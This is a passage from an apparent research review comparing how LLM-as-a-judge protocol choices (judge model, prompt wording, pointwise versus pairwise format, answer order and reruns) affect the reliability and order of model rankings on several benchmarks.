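Norman and colleagues found two clear examples of judges that were consistent but favoured one answer position. They ran each judge several times at temperature zero and also swapped the order of the answers. Qwen 3 8B had a test-retest reliability of 0.992, close to the maximum of 1, yet one position won about 69% of its verdicts when it should have won 50%. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the reliability was 0.988 and the favoured position won 62.5%. High test-retest reliability doesn't show that a judge is evaluating the answers, because a judge that always picked the first one would also be perfectly reliable.

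Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 showed little position bias as judges, with the favoured position winning less than 51% of verdicts. For GPT-5.4 it won about 58%, which is a reason to judge each pair in both orders when building a reference ranking. The full pairwise ranking in the SEAL experiment used only one order per pair.

Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation on MT-Bench between the difference in the answers' length and the verdict (below 0.011 for all 21 judges). This doesn't rule out the effects Tripathi and colleagues found, because deliberate padding may affect judges differently from ordinary differences in length. Norman and colleagues also used a single prompt and warn against assuming that the result applies to other prompts.

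### What agreement with the reference can establish

Even if full pairwise judging were the best available protocol, a ranking close to it wouldn't necessarily be accurate. Suppose the full pairwise ranking has a correlation of r with the true order of quality, and another method has a correlation of s with the full pairwise ranking. The other method's correlation with the true order must then lie between

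rs − √((1 − r²)(1 − s²)) and rs + √((1 − r²)(1 − s²)).

On HumanEval, s is 0.95 for both SEAL and pointwise grading. If r is 0.8, the range is 0.57 to 0.95, so either method could be clearly better or clearly worse than the reference. A method that found the true order exactly would score only 0.8 against the reference, so it would look less accurate than both.

The comparison also favours methods that resemble the reference. SEAL and the plain bracket use the same pairwise prompt as full pairwise judging, so if GPT-5.5 has a bias under that prompt, it will tend to affect all three and count as agreement.

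Agreement with full pairwise judging shows how well a cheaper method predicts the full pairwise results. This is useful to a tester who already trusts pairwise verdicts, but it can't justify that trust.

### Where the premises hold

How far the first three premises hold depends on the benchmark:

| Benchmark | What regrading could reveal | Criteria that go beyond the benchmark | Whether a judge can detect the difference |
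|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | bugs that the tests miss | readability | doubtful for older judges, more likely for newer ones |
| GSM8K | flawed reasoning and errors in the key | clarity | good on final answers, weaker on gaps in reasoning |
| MMLU | errors in the key | helpfulness, safety and style | little to judge if the answer is a letter |
| BFCL | valid calls that the parser rejects | form of the response | no direct evidence here |

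The argument is strongest for HumanEval and GSM8K, if the judge looks for bugs and faulty steps and leaves other pairs tied. It is weakest for MMLU, where most of the criteria have nothing to do with choosing the right letter. There is little need for the argument on BFCL, because it is hardly saturated for these models.

The fourth premise is more plausible for work like the legal memos, where answers differ in many ways and there is no answer key. On saturated benchmarks with short answers, comparing every pair gives the judge more chances to detect a real difference, but also many more chances to choose between equally good answers.

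## Which protocol choices move rankings most

Besides deciding whether the judge sees one answer or two, a tester chooses the judge model, the wording of its instructions, the form of its verdict and the order of the answers. Each of these choices can change the result, and so can running the same setup again. The sizes of these effects are hard to compare because studies measure different things. Some count changed verdicts, some report how far a score moves, and only a few rank the same candidate models under both versions of the protocol.

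### Why more tasks can't settle a disagreement between judges

If one judge likes a candidate's terse style on every task and another dislikes it, adding 1,000 tasks makes each judge's average more precise but doesn't close the gap between them. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) measured this kind of disagreement with about 350,000 judgments. Nine judges each scored every answer three times, from 0 to 5, using one general rubric. Most of the data cover 42 candidates (14 models with three prompt configurations each).

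The analysis treats each score as a sum of effects from the candidate, the task, the judge, their combinations and random variation. A judge that gives everyone half a point too much doesn't disturb the ranking, and neither does a task that everyone finds hard. The errors that matter are the ones that favour some candidates over others. With n(t) tasks, n(j) judges and n(r) runs, their variance is

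error = V(ct)/n(t) + V(cj)/n(j) + V(ctj)/(n(t) × n(j)) + V(run)/(n(t) × n(j) × n(r)).

V(ct) is large if candidates are good at different tasks. V(cj) is large if judges disagree about the candidates across all tasks. V(ctj) covers disagreements between judges that arise only on particular tasks, and V(run) is the variation between identical runs. Adding tasks shrinks every term except V(cj)/n(j), which shrinks only if the tester adds judges.

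If V(c) is the variance of the real differences between candidates, the reliability of the scores is V(c)/(V(c) + error). With one judge and unlimited tasks, it can't rise above

ceiling = V(c) / (V(c) + V(cj)).

The ceiling is also the expected correlation between two judges' average scores if both graded unlimited tasks. For example, if V(c) is 6 and V(cj) is 4, the ceiling is 0.6. Averaging two judges' scores halves V(cj) to 2 and raises the ceiling to 0.75.

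These are the ceilings for three public sets of tasks:

| Task set | Nine judges | Six current judges |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 0.600 | 0.798 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 0.706 | 0.829 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.792 | 0.918 |

The larger panel adds three judges to the six current ones: a deliberately weak judge, an older model, and another provider's copy of one judge. Anand bases the main result on the six current judges because nobody would choose the other three today. A single current judge meets a common reliability threshold of 0.8 on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard if there are enough tasks, but falls just short on MT-Bench.

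The variances from the nine-judge panel imply that MT-Bench would need 25 judges to reach 0.8 with only 30 tasks, but about five with its full 80 tasks. The 30-task figure is so high because the task term alone accounts for most of the permitted error. Tasks and judges therefore can't fully replace each other.

A ranking can be highly reliable across a whole pool and still be poor at the top. Anand estimates a 45% to 49% chance that a single judge puts two adjacent entries in the true top ten in the wrong order. Their true scores differ by only about 0.01 points on the five-point scale.

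### Changing the format

Anand also had four judges compare 12 candidates' answers with those of a fixed baseline, GPT-4o mini, on 24 tasks and in both answer orders. The ceiling rose to 0.986, which means the judges almost completely agreed about which candidates did better against the baseline. When Anand dropped the models from 2023, the ceiling was still between 0.954 and 0.974.

This is strong evidence that judges agree more when they compare answers, but the format wasn't the only difference. The pairwise pool was much smaller, and its candidates' win rates ranged widely, from 10% to 87%. Anand's argument that even the low ends of the uncertainty ranges are above the pointwise ceilings holds for the nine-judge ceilings only. Without the older models, the low end is 0.824, slightly below what six current judges reached on AlpacaEval 2 and well below their ceiling on Arena-Hard.

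Comparing answers also adds position bias. A candidate won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first than when it came second. That difference is larger than the median improvement in 53 published win-rate comparisons, which was 7.0 points.

If every candidate appears first against the same baseline, a constant bonus for appearing first doesn't change their ranking. But the bonus varied between candidates, with a standard deviation of 7.3 points and a maximum of 25. If two candidates have the same average win rate over both orders but bonuses of 3 and 15 points, the second leads by 6 points when both always appear first, which is half the difference between their bonuses.

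RankJudge (Tang et al.) compared pairwise and pointwise judging by ranking judges instead of candidates. It gave 21 judges 100 pairs of conversations, each with a flaw planted in one of the two. In the pairwise version, the judge chose the better conversation. In the pointwise version, it scored each conversation separately from 1 to 10, and the one with the higher score counted as its choice.

The two rankings of judges had a Spearman's rho of 0.81 and a Kendall's tau of 0.66, so about one pair of judges in six changed order. The best judge for comparing answers may therefore not be the best for scoring them. The result doesn't show how far the candidates on a leaderboard would move.

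*The Coin Flip Judge?* had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini compare two good answers to each of 29 questions 50 times, and also score each answer 50 times. The two answers' average scores differed by only 0.19 points out of 10 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.36 for GPT-4.1-mini. Yet in the pairwise runs, an average of 86.4% of verdicts matched the judge's most common verdict for that question. A judge can choose the same winner quite consistently even when it gives the two answers nearly the same score.

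Without labels for the better answer, the study can't show whether these preferences reflect real differences in quality.

The main evidence on model rankings for the four reasoning benchmarks is still the SEAL experiment by Chen and colleagues, which kept the answers and the judge fixed. Kendall's tau between the rankings from plain pointwise grading and full pairwise judging is 0.64 on GSM8K, 0.71 on MMLU and 0.86 on both HumanEval and BFCL. This means that two to five of the 28 pairs of models change order, depending on the benchmark.

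With the fixed rubric, tau falls to 0.14 on GSM8K and to exactly 0 on HumanEval. Those rubric scores were almost tied, though, so the usual effect of format is probably closer to the first set of figures.

### Changing the instructions

A tester can also keep the format and change what the prompt asks for. Anand did this by comparing the general rubric with MT-Bench's own template, which uses a 1-to-10 scale and gives the judge reference answers for mathematics, reasoning and coding. The comparison used the same 38 candidates, 33 tasks and eight judges.

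The ceiling rose from 0.623 to 0.798, and the number of judges needed for a reliability of 0.8 with 30 tasks fell from 18 to three. Differences between candidates accounted for 8.4% of the variation in scores, up from 4.8%. The template changed the wording, the scale and the reference answers together, so it isn't clear which of these changes helped. The study measured the reliability of scores and didn't report how many places each candidate moved.

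Yorke separated the effects of some of these choices in an experiment on 500 Arena-Hard prompts. The judge, GPT-4.1, compared fixed answers from GPT-4.1 mini and o3-mini in both orders. Yorke tested all eight combinations of two sets of criteria, two output formats, and the presence or absence of a sentence describing the task as coding assistance. Scores run from 0 to 100, and 50 means the two models are tied.

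| Change from the default setup | Change in GPT-4.1 mini's score | Outcomes that changed | Excess over unchanged reruns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding the coding description | +0.47 | 23.3% | 3.8 points |
| Putting accuracy first | −0.49 | 26.9% | 6.7 points |
| Asking for the label alone | −4.09 | 41.6% | 28.2 points |
| Accuracy first, label alone | −3.96 | 46.6% | 35.0 points |

Putting accuracy first hardly moved the score. Asking for the verdict label without any reasoning had a much larger effect, lowering the score from 53.5 to 49.4. The share of ties rose from 18.5% to 43.5%, while only 4.0% of prompts switched from one winner to the other. The extra ties may explain most of the drop, because ties pull a score towards 50.

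The label-only version of the default prompt also dropped the instructions to write a reference answer and look for errors. The accuracy-first prompts never asked for a reference answer, but their label-only version still scored about 3.5 points lower. Leaving out the reasoning therefore probably lowers the score on its own.

A four-point fall can move a model down several places on a leaderboard where neighbouring models score within about two points of each other. But Yorke regraded only one model, and the ranking would not change if the label-only prompt lowered every model's score by the same amount. The risk of a misleading ranking is greatest when a tester grades a new model with a revised prompt and compares its score with the other models' old scores.

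Even small changes in the wording of a judge prompt can change scores substantially. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, wrote 12 versions of a prompt that asks whether a response is harmful. Claude Sonnet 4.6 used every version to judge the same set of six models' responses to 400 requests from HarmBench, a safety benchmark. Half of the prompts told the judge to assess each claim separately, and the other half told it to assess the response as a whole. Half of the 12 gave the judge an expert persona, and the rest used neutral language.

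These are the shares of responses that the judge called harmful under three of the prompts:

| Candidate | By claim, expert, version 2 | Whole response, neutral, version 3 | Whole response, expert, version 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.3% | 37.5% | 29.0% |
| GLM-5 | 8.3% | 23.0% | 15.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.8% | 21.8% | 16.8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 3.9% | 17.5% | 11.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.2% | 5.2% | 4.5% |
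| MiniMax M2 | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% |

DeepSeek V3's harmful rate nearly triples between the first two prompts, but the six models stay in the same order. The third prompt swaps GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Across all 12 prompts, the average tau between rankings is 0.89, so switching from one prompt to another reverses, on average, fewer than one of the 15 pairs of models.

Surface wording caused most of the variation in scores. DeepSeek V3's rate could vary by 20.1 points across three prompts with the same structure and framing. The third version of each prompt was consistently the strictest, though its instructions didn't set a stricter standard. Zhang didn't rerun the same prompts, so some of the smaller differences may be random.

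*The Coin Flip Judge?* also tested rewording on ten questions, and a second prompt with the same meaning changed the majority verdict in 25% of cases. This figure isn't comparable with Zhang's tau because it concerns verdicts on individual questions.

### Changing the judge model

*How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) varied the judge and its prompt in the same experiment. For the rating task, it combined ten judge models, four rating scales and three levels of prompt detail, for a total of 120 designs. Each design rated more than 500 sentences for sentiment and more than 500 for toxicity, all of which people had also rated.

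The classification task had 60 judge designs, one for each combination of the ten models, three prompts and two levels of reasoning effort. The judges saw 600 answers to very difficult questions, together with the correct answers, and decided whether each of the 600 was right.

The table shows the average effect of changing one choice while keeping the others fixed. The rating columns show how far the judge's average bias moved, in points on a 1–7 scale. The other columns show the share of verdicts that changed, first for all 600 answers and then for the 47 on which the designs disagreed most.

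| Choice | Sentiment | Toxicity | All answers | Ambiguous answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge model | 0.08 | 0.15 | 4.1% | 36.5% |
| Prompt detail | 0.05 | 0.15 | 2.5% | 17.5% |
| Rating scale | 0.06 | 0.19 | – | – |
| Reasoning effort | – | – | 2.0% | 13.5% |

Vaugrante and Hagendorff call the judge model the dominant source of variance. The table mostly supports this, but the rating scale had a larger effect on toxicity than the judge model did. Most of that effect came from one scale that ran from −3 to 3, probably because judges read zero as "neutral" instead of as the midpoint. Without that scale, the effect falls from 0.19 to 0.07.

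Judge models also differed in the kinds of mistakes they made. Their accuracy on the classification task ranged only from 92.7% to 98.3%, but some erred mostly by accepting wrong answers and others mostly by rejecting right ones. More detailed prompts made judges stricter. Accepted wrong answers made up 81.3% of errors with the shortest prompt and 52.4% with the longest.

None of this is a ranking of candidate models, since one model wrote all 600 answers.

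*REIFE* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested many more prompting methods, pairing each of 25 open-weight judge models with each of 15 pairwise methods. It measured how often each combination agreed with human labels on four datasets. The methods included simply asking for the better answer, staging a debate between several roles, and writing separate notes on each answer before comparing them.

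Accuracy varied more between models (50.3% to 84.2%, averaged over the methods) than between methods (60.8% to 67.9%, averaged over the models). The best method on average had the model write notes on each answer first, and it scored only 1.7 points higher than the plain request. Most of the more complex methods did worse than the plain request.

The judge model's effect looks so large here partly because the pool included very weak models. Among capable judges, the choice of model and the choice of prompt mattered about equally. The five best models averaged between 78.5% and 84.2%, a range of 5.7 points. With GPT-4o as the judge, the plain request and the prompts from three well-known benchmarks ranged from 81.1% to 85.7%, or 4.6 points.

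The same reasoning explains why judge rankings were stable in the REIFE study but not in Vaugrante and Hagendorff's. In REIFE, the judges' ranking under the plain method correlated with their ranking by average accuracy over all 15 methods (rho = 0.983), although the average includes the plain method, which somewhat inflates the correlation. Vaugrante and Hagendorff found no stable best judge, and GLM-5.3 ranked anywhere from first to ninth on toxicity. Their judges all performed well and similarly, so small changes could reorder them.

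Better prompts don't necessarily make up for a weaker judge. Tang and colleagues tried four revised prompts on Claude Opus 4.7, which had done worse than expected at finding the planted flaws, but none brought it up to the level of Claude Opus 4.6 or Claude Sonnet 4.6.

Ayyagari provides the most direct evidence on candidate rankings. Four judges compared the same answers from ten candidates with a fixed baseline's answers, under one set of instructions. These are the values of tau between the judges' rankings:

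| Pair of judges | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.64 | 0.96 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.42 | – |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.56 | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.78 | – |

A tau of 0.42 means that Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked about 13 of the 45 pairs of candidates in opposite orders. Even two successive versions of Claude Sonnet disagreed on five pairs. On AlpacaEval 2, changing the judge from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Claude Sonnet 4.5 reversed only about one pair, so the size of the effect depends heavily on the benchmark.

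Some of the disagreement on Arena-Hard may come from the 2,048-token limit on the candidates' stored answers. It cut off some of the longer ones, and judges may penalise unfinished answers differently. Gemini 2.5 Pro may also have favoured its own answers, as it was the only judge to rank itself above Qwen3 235B. All three Claude judges preferred the Qwen model.

Two judges can give a model similar scores but disagree on many individual outcomes. When Yorke replaced GPT-4.1 with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge, GPT-4.1 mini's score moved by only 0.18 points, but 38.3% of the outcomes changed. That was 19.0 percentage points more than when the GPT-4.1 judge was rerun without changes.

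### Changing nothing

Unchanged reruns are the baseline for all these effects. In Yorke's unchanged reruns, GPT-4.1 mini scored 52.8, 54.0 and 53.5, which moved it from 11th place to 7th and back. An average of 21.2% of the outcomes differed between runs, but most of these changes cancelled out in the score. Between the first two runs, 56 outcomes moved in GPT-4.1 mini's favour and 49 against it.

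Outcomes changed mostly in close comparisons. When the judge had been evenly balanced in a separate run, 43.4% of outcomes changed on a rerun, compared with about 5% when it had shown a strong preference. The label-only setup was far more repeatable than the default, with 5.6% of outcomes changing, even though its verdicts were very different from the default's.

Ayyagari ran each judge ten times. On Arena-Hard, the average tau between two runs of the same judge was 0.96 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.98 for Claude Haiku 4.5, 0.90 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.92 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Most of the differences between judges are clearly larger than the differences between runs of the same judge, so they aren't just random variation.

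With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the main judge, the top one, top three and top five models were the same in all ten runs. Four to six of the nine pairs of neighbouring models in its rankings were indistinguishable, mostly because the number of prompts was limited. But with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge, the members of the top three changed in at least half of the comparisons between runs.

How often a judge changes its verdicts between runs is a poor guide to how often its top five changes. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed only 0.13% of its Arena-Hard verdicts between runs, about one-fortieth of Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate. But its top five changed in at least 36% of comparisons between runs, because two candidates were nearly tied for fifth place.

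The useful number of reruns depends on the purpose. *The Coin Flip Judge?* found that a question needed 11 runs on average for the majority verdict to have a 95% chance of matching the majority of 50 runs. The temperature was 1 and the answer order varied, so the runs were noisier than in a more controlled setup. Someone who needs correct labels for individual answers might want that many. For comparing candidates, Anand found that a single run was best at every budget tested, and that the remaining calls should go to more tasks and more judges. With 360 calls per candidate on MT-Bench, the best split was 60 tasks, six judges and one run.

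A rerun also has to get new replies from the judges. In Anand's first attempt, the service that passed requests to the judges answered 99.8% of repeated calls with a stored copy of the earlier reply, which would have made the judges look perfectly consistent.

### The effects side by side

The table groups the main results by what each study measured. Every comparison kept the graded material fixed except Anand's comparison of pointwise and pairwise judging, which also used fewer candidates and judges.

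| Study | Held fixed | Changed | Measured | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | judge, eight candidates | pointwise to full pairwise | candidate ranks | tau 0.64 to 0.86 |
| Zhang | judge, six candidates | 12 prompt wordings | candidate ranks | average tau 0.89 |
| Ayyagari | prompt, ten candidates | judge model | candidate ranks | tau 0.42 to 0.96 |
| Ayyagari | everything | unchanged rerun, Arena-Hard | candidate ranks | average tau 0.90 to 0.98 |
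| Yorke | everything | unchanged rerun | one candidate's rank | 11th, 7th, 11th of 28 |
| Tang and colleagues | 21 judges, 100 pairs | pointwise to pairwise | judge ranks | tau 0.66 |
| Anand | task source, scoring by judges | pointwise to pairwise | reliability ceiling | 0.600–0.918 to 0.986 |
| Anand | candidates, tasks, judges | general rubric to MT-Bench template | reliability ceiling | 0.623 to 0.798 |
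| Anand | candidates, tasks, judges | second place to first | win rate | 8.6 points |
| Yorke | judge, two models' answers | reasoning to label alone | score | −4.09 points |
| Vaugrante and Hagendorff | 600 answers | judge model | single verdicts | 4.1% changed |
| Vaugrante and Hagendorff | 600 answers | prompt detail | single verdicts | 2.5% changed |
| Liu and colleagues | four datasets | 25 judge models | accuracy of verdicts | 50.3% to 84.2% |
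| Liu and colleagues | four datasets | 15 pairwise methods | accuracy of verdicts | 60.8% to 67.9% |
| *The Coin Flip Judge?* | judge, two answers | prompt wording | majority verdicts | 25% changed |

Only the rows on candidate ranks are direct evidence of what reorders a leaderboard. In those rows, changing the judge model has the widest range of effects, and changing the format can matter about as much. Rewording the prompt usually changes ranks less, although it can change scores enormously. This order is tentative because the rows come from different candidates and benchmarks, and any protocol change can reorder candidates more easily when their scores are close.

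### Whether the protocol or the judge matters more

Anand concludes that protocol design matters more than panel size, while Vaugrante and Hagendorff conclude that the judge model matters most. These conclusions don't conflict, because they answer different questions. Anand compared improving the protocol with adding judges. Vaugrante and Hagendorff compared changing the judge model with changing the scale, the prompt's detail and the reasoning effort. Their judges always assessed one item at a time, so they didn't test the switch to pairwise judging, which had the largest effect in Anand's experiment.

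Anand's own results show that the choice of judges matters too. On MT-Bench, leaving three judges out of the panel raised the ceiling from 0.600 to 0.798, while switching to MT-Bench's template raised it from 0.623 to 0.798.

The judge model can be the most important choice under one protocol and a minor one under another. Under the general rubric, judges often disagreed about which candidates were better, so replacing the judge could change the ranking. When judges compared answers with a baseline, they mostly agreed, and the choice of judge mattered less. A good rubric may also reduce the judge's effect. In Prosa, three judges using filtered checklists produced the same ranking.

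Ayyagari's results are a reason not to rely on this too much. Ayyagari's judges also compared each candidate with a fixed baseline, but the rankings from Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on Arena-Hard agreed much less than a ceiling of 0.986 would suggest. Anand's candidates were easier to tell apart, and Anand's judges saw both answer orders, while Ayyagari always showed the baseline first. The unfinished answers may also account for some of the difference.

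No study has varied format, wording, judge model and reruns in combination on HumanEval, GSM8K, MMLU and BFCL. The SEAL experiment changed the format but used only GPT-5.5 as judge. The studies that changed the judge used chat questions, sentences or safety tests, which are more subjective to grade than a sum or a function call. Judges may agree more on GSM8K because its answers are objectively right or wrong, or they may agree less because almost all the models' answers are correct and differ only in presentation.

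An experiment could settle which protocol choices move rankings most by testing every combination of two formats, three wordings and four judges. Running each combination twice would produce 48 rankings per benchmark. If every judge cost as much as Chen and colleagues estimated for GPT-5.5, plain pointwise grading and full pairwise judging of the eight HumanEval candidates would together cost about $4,600. Judging each pair in both orders would nearly double the total.
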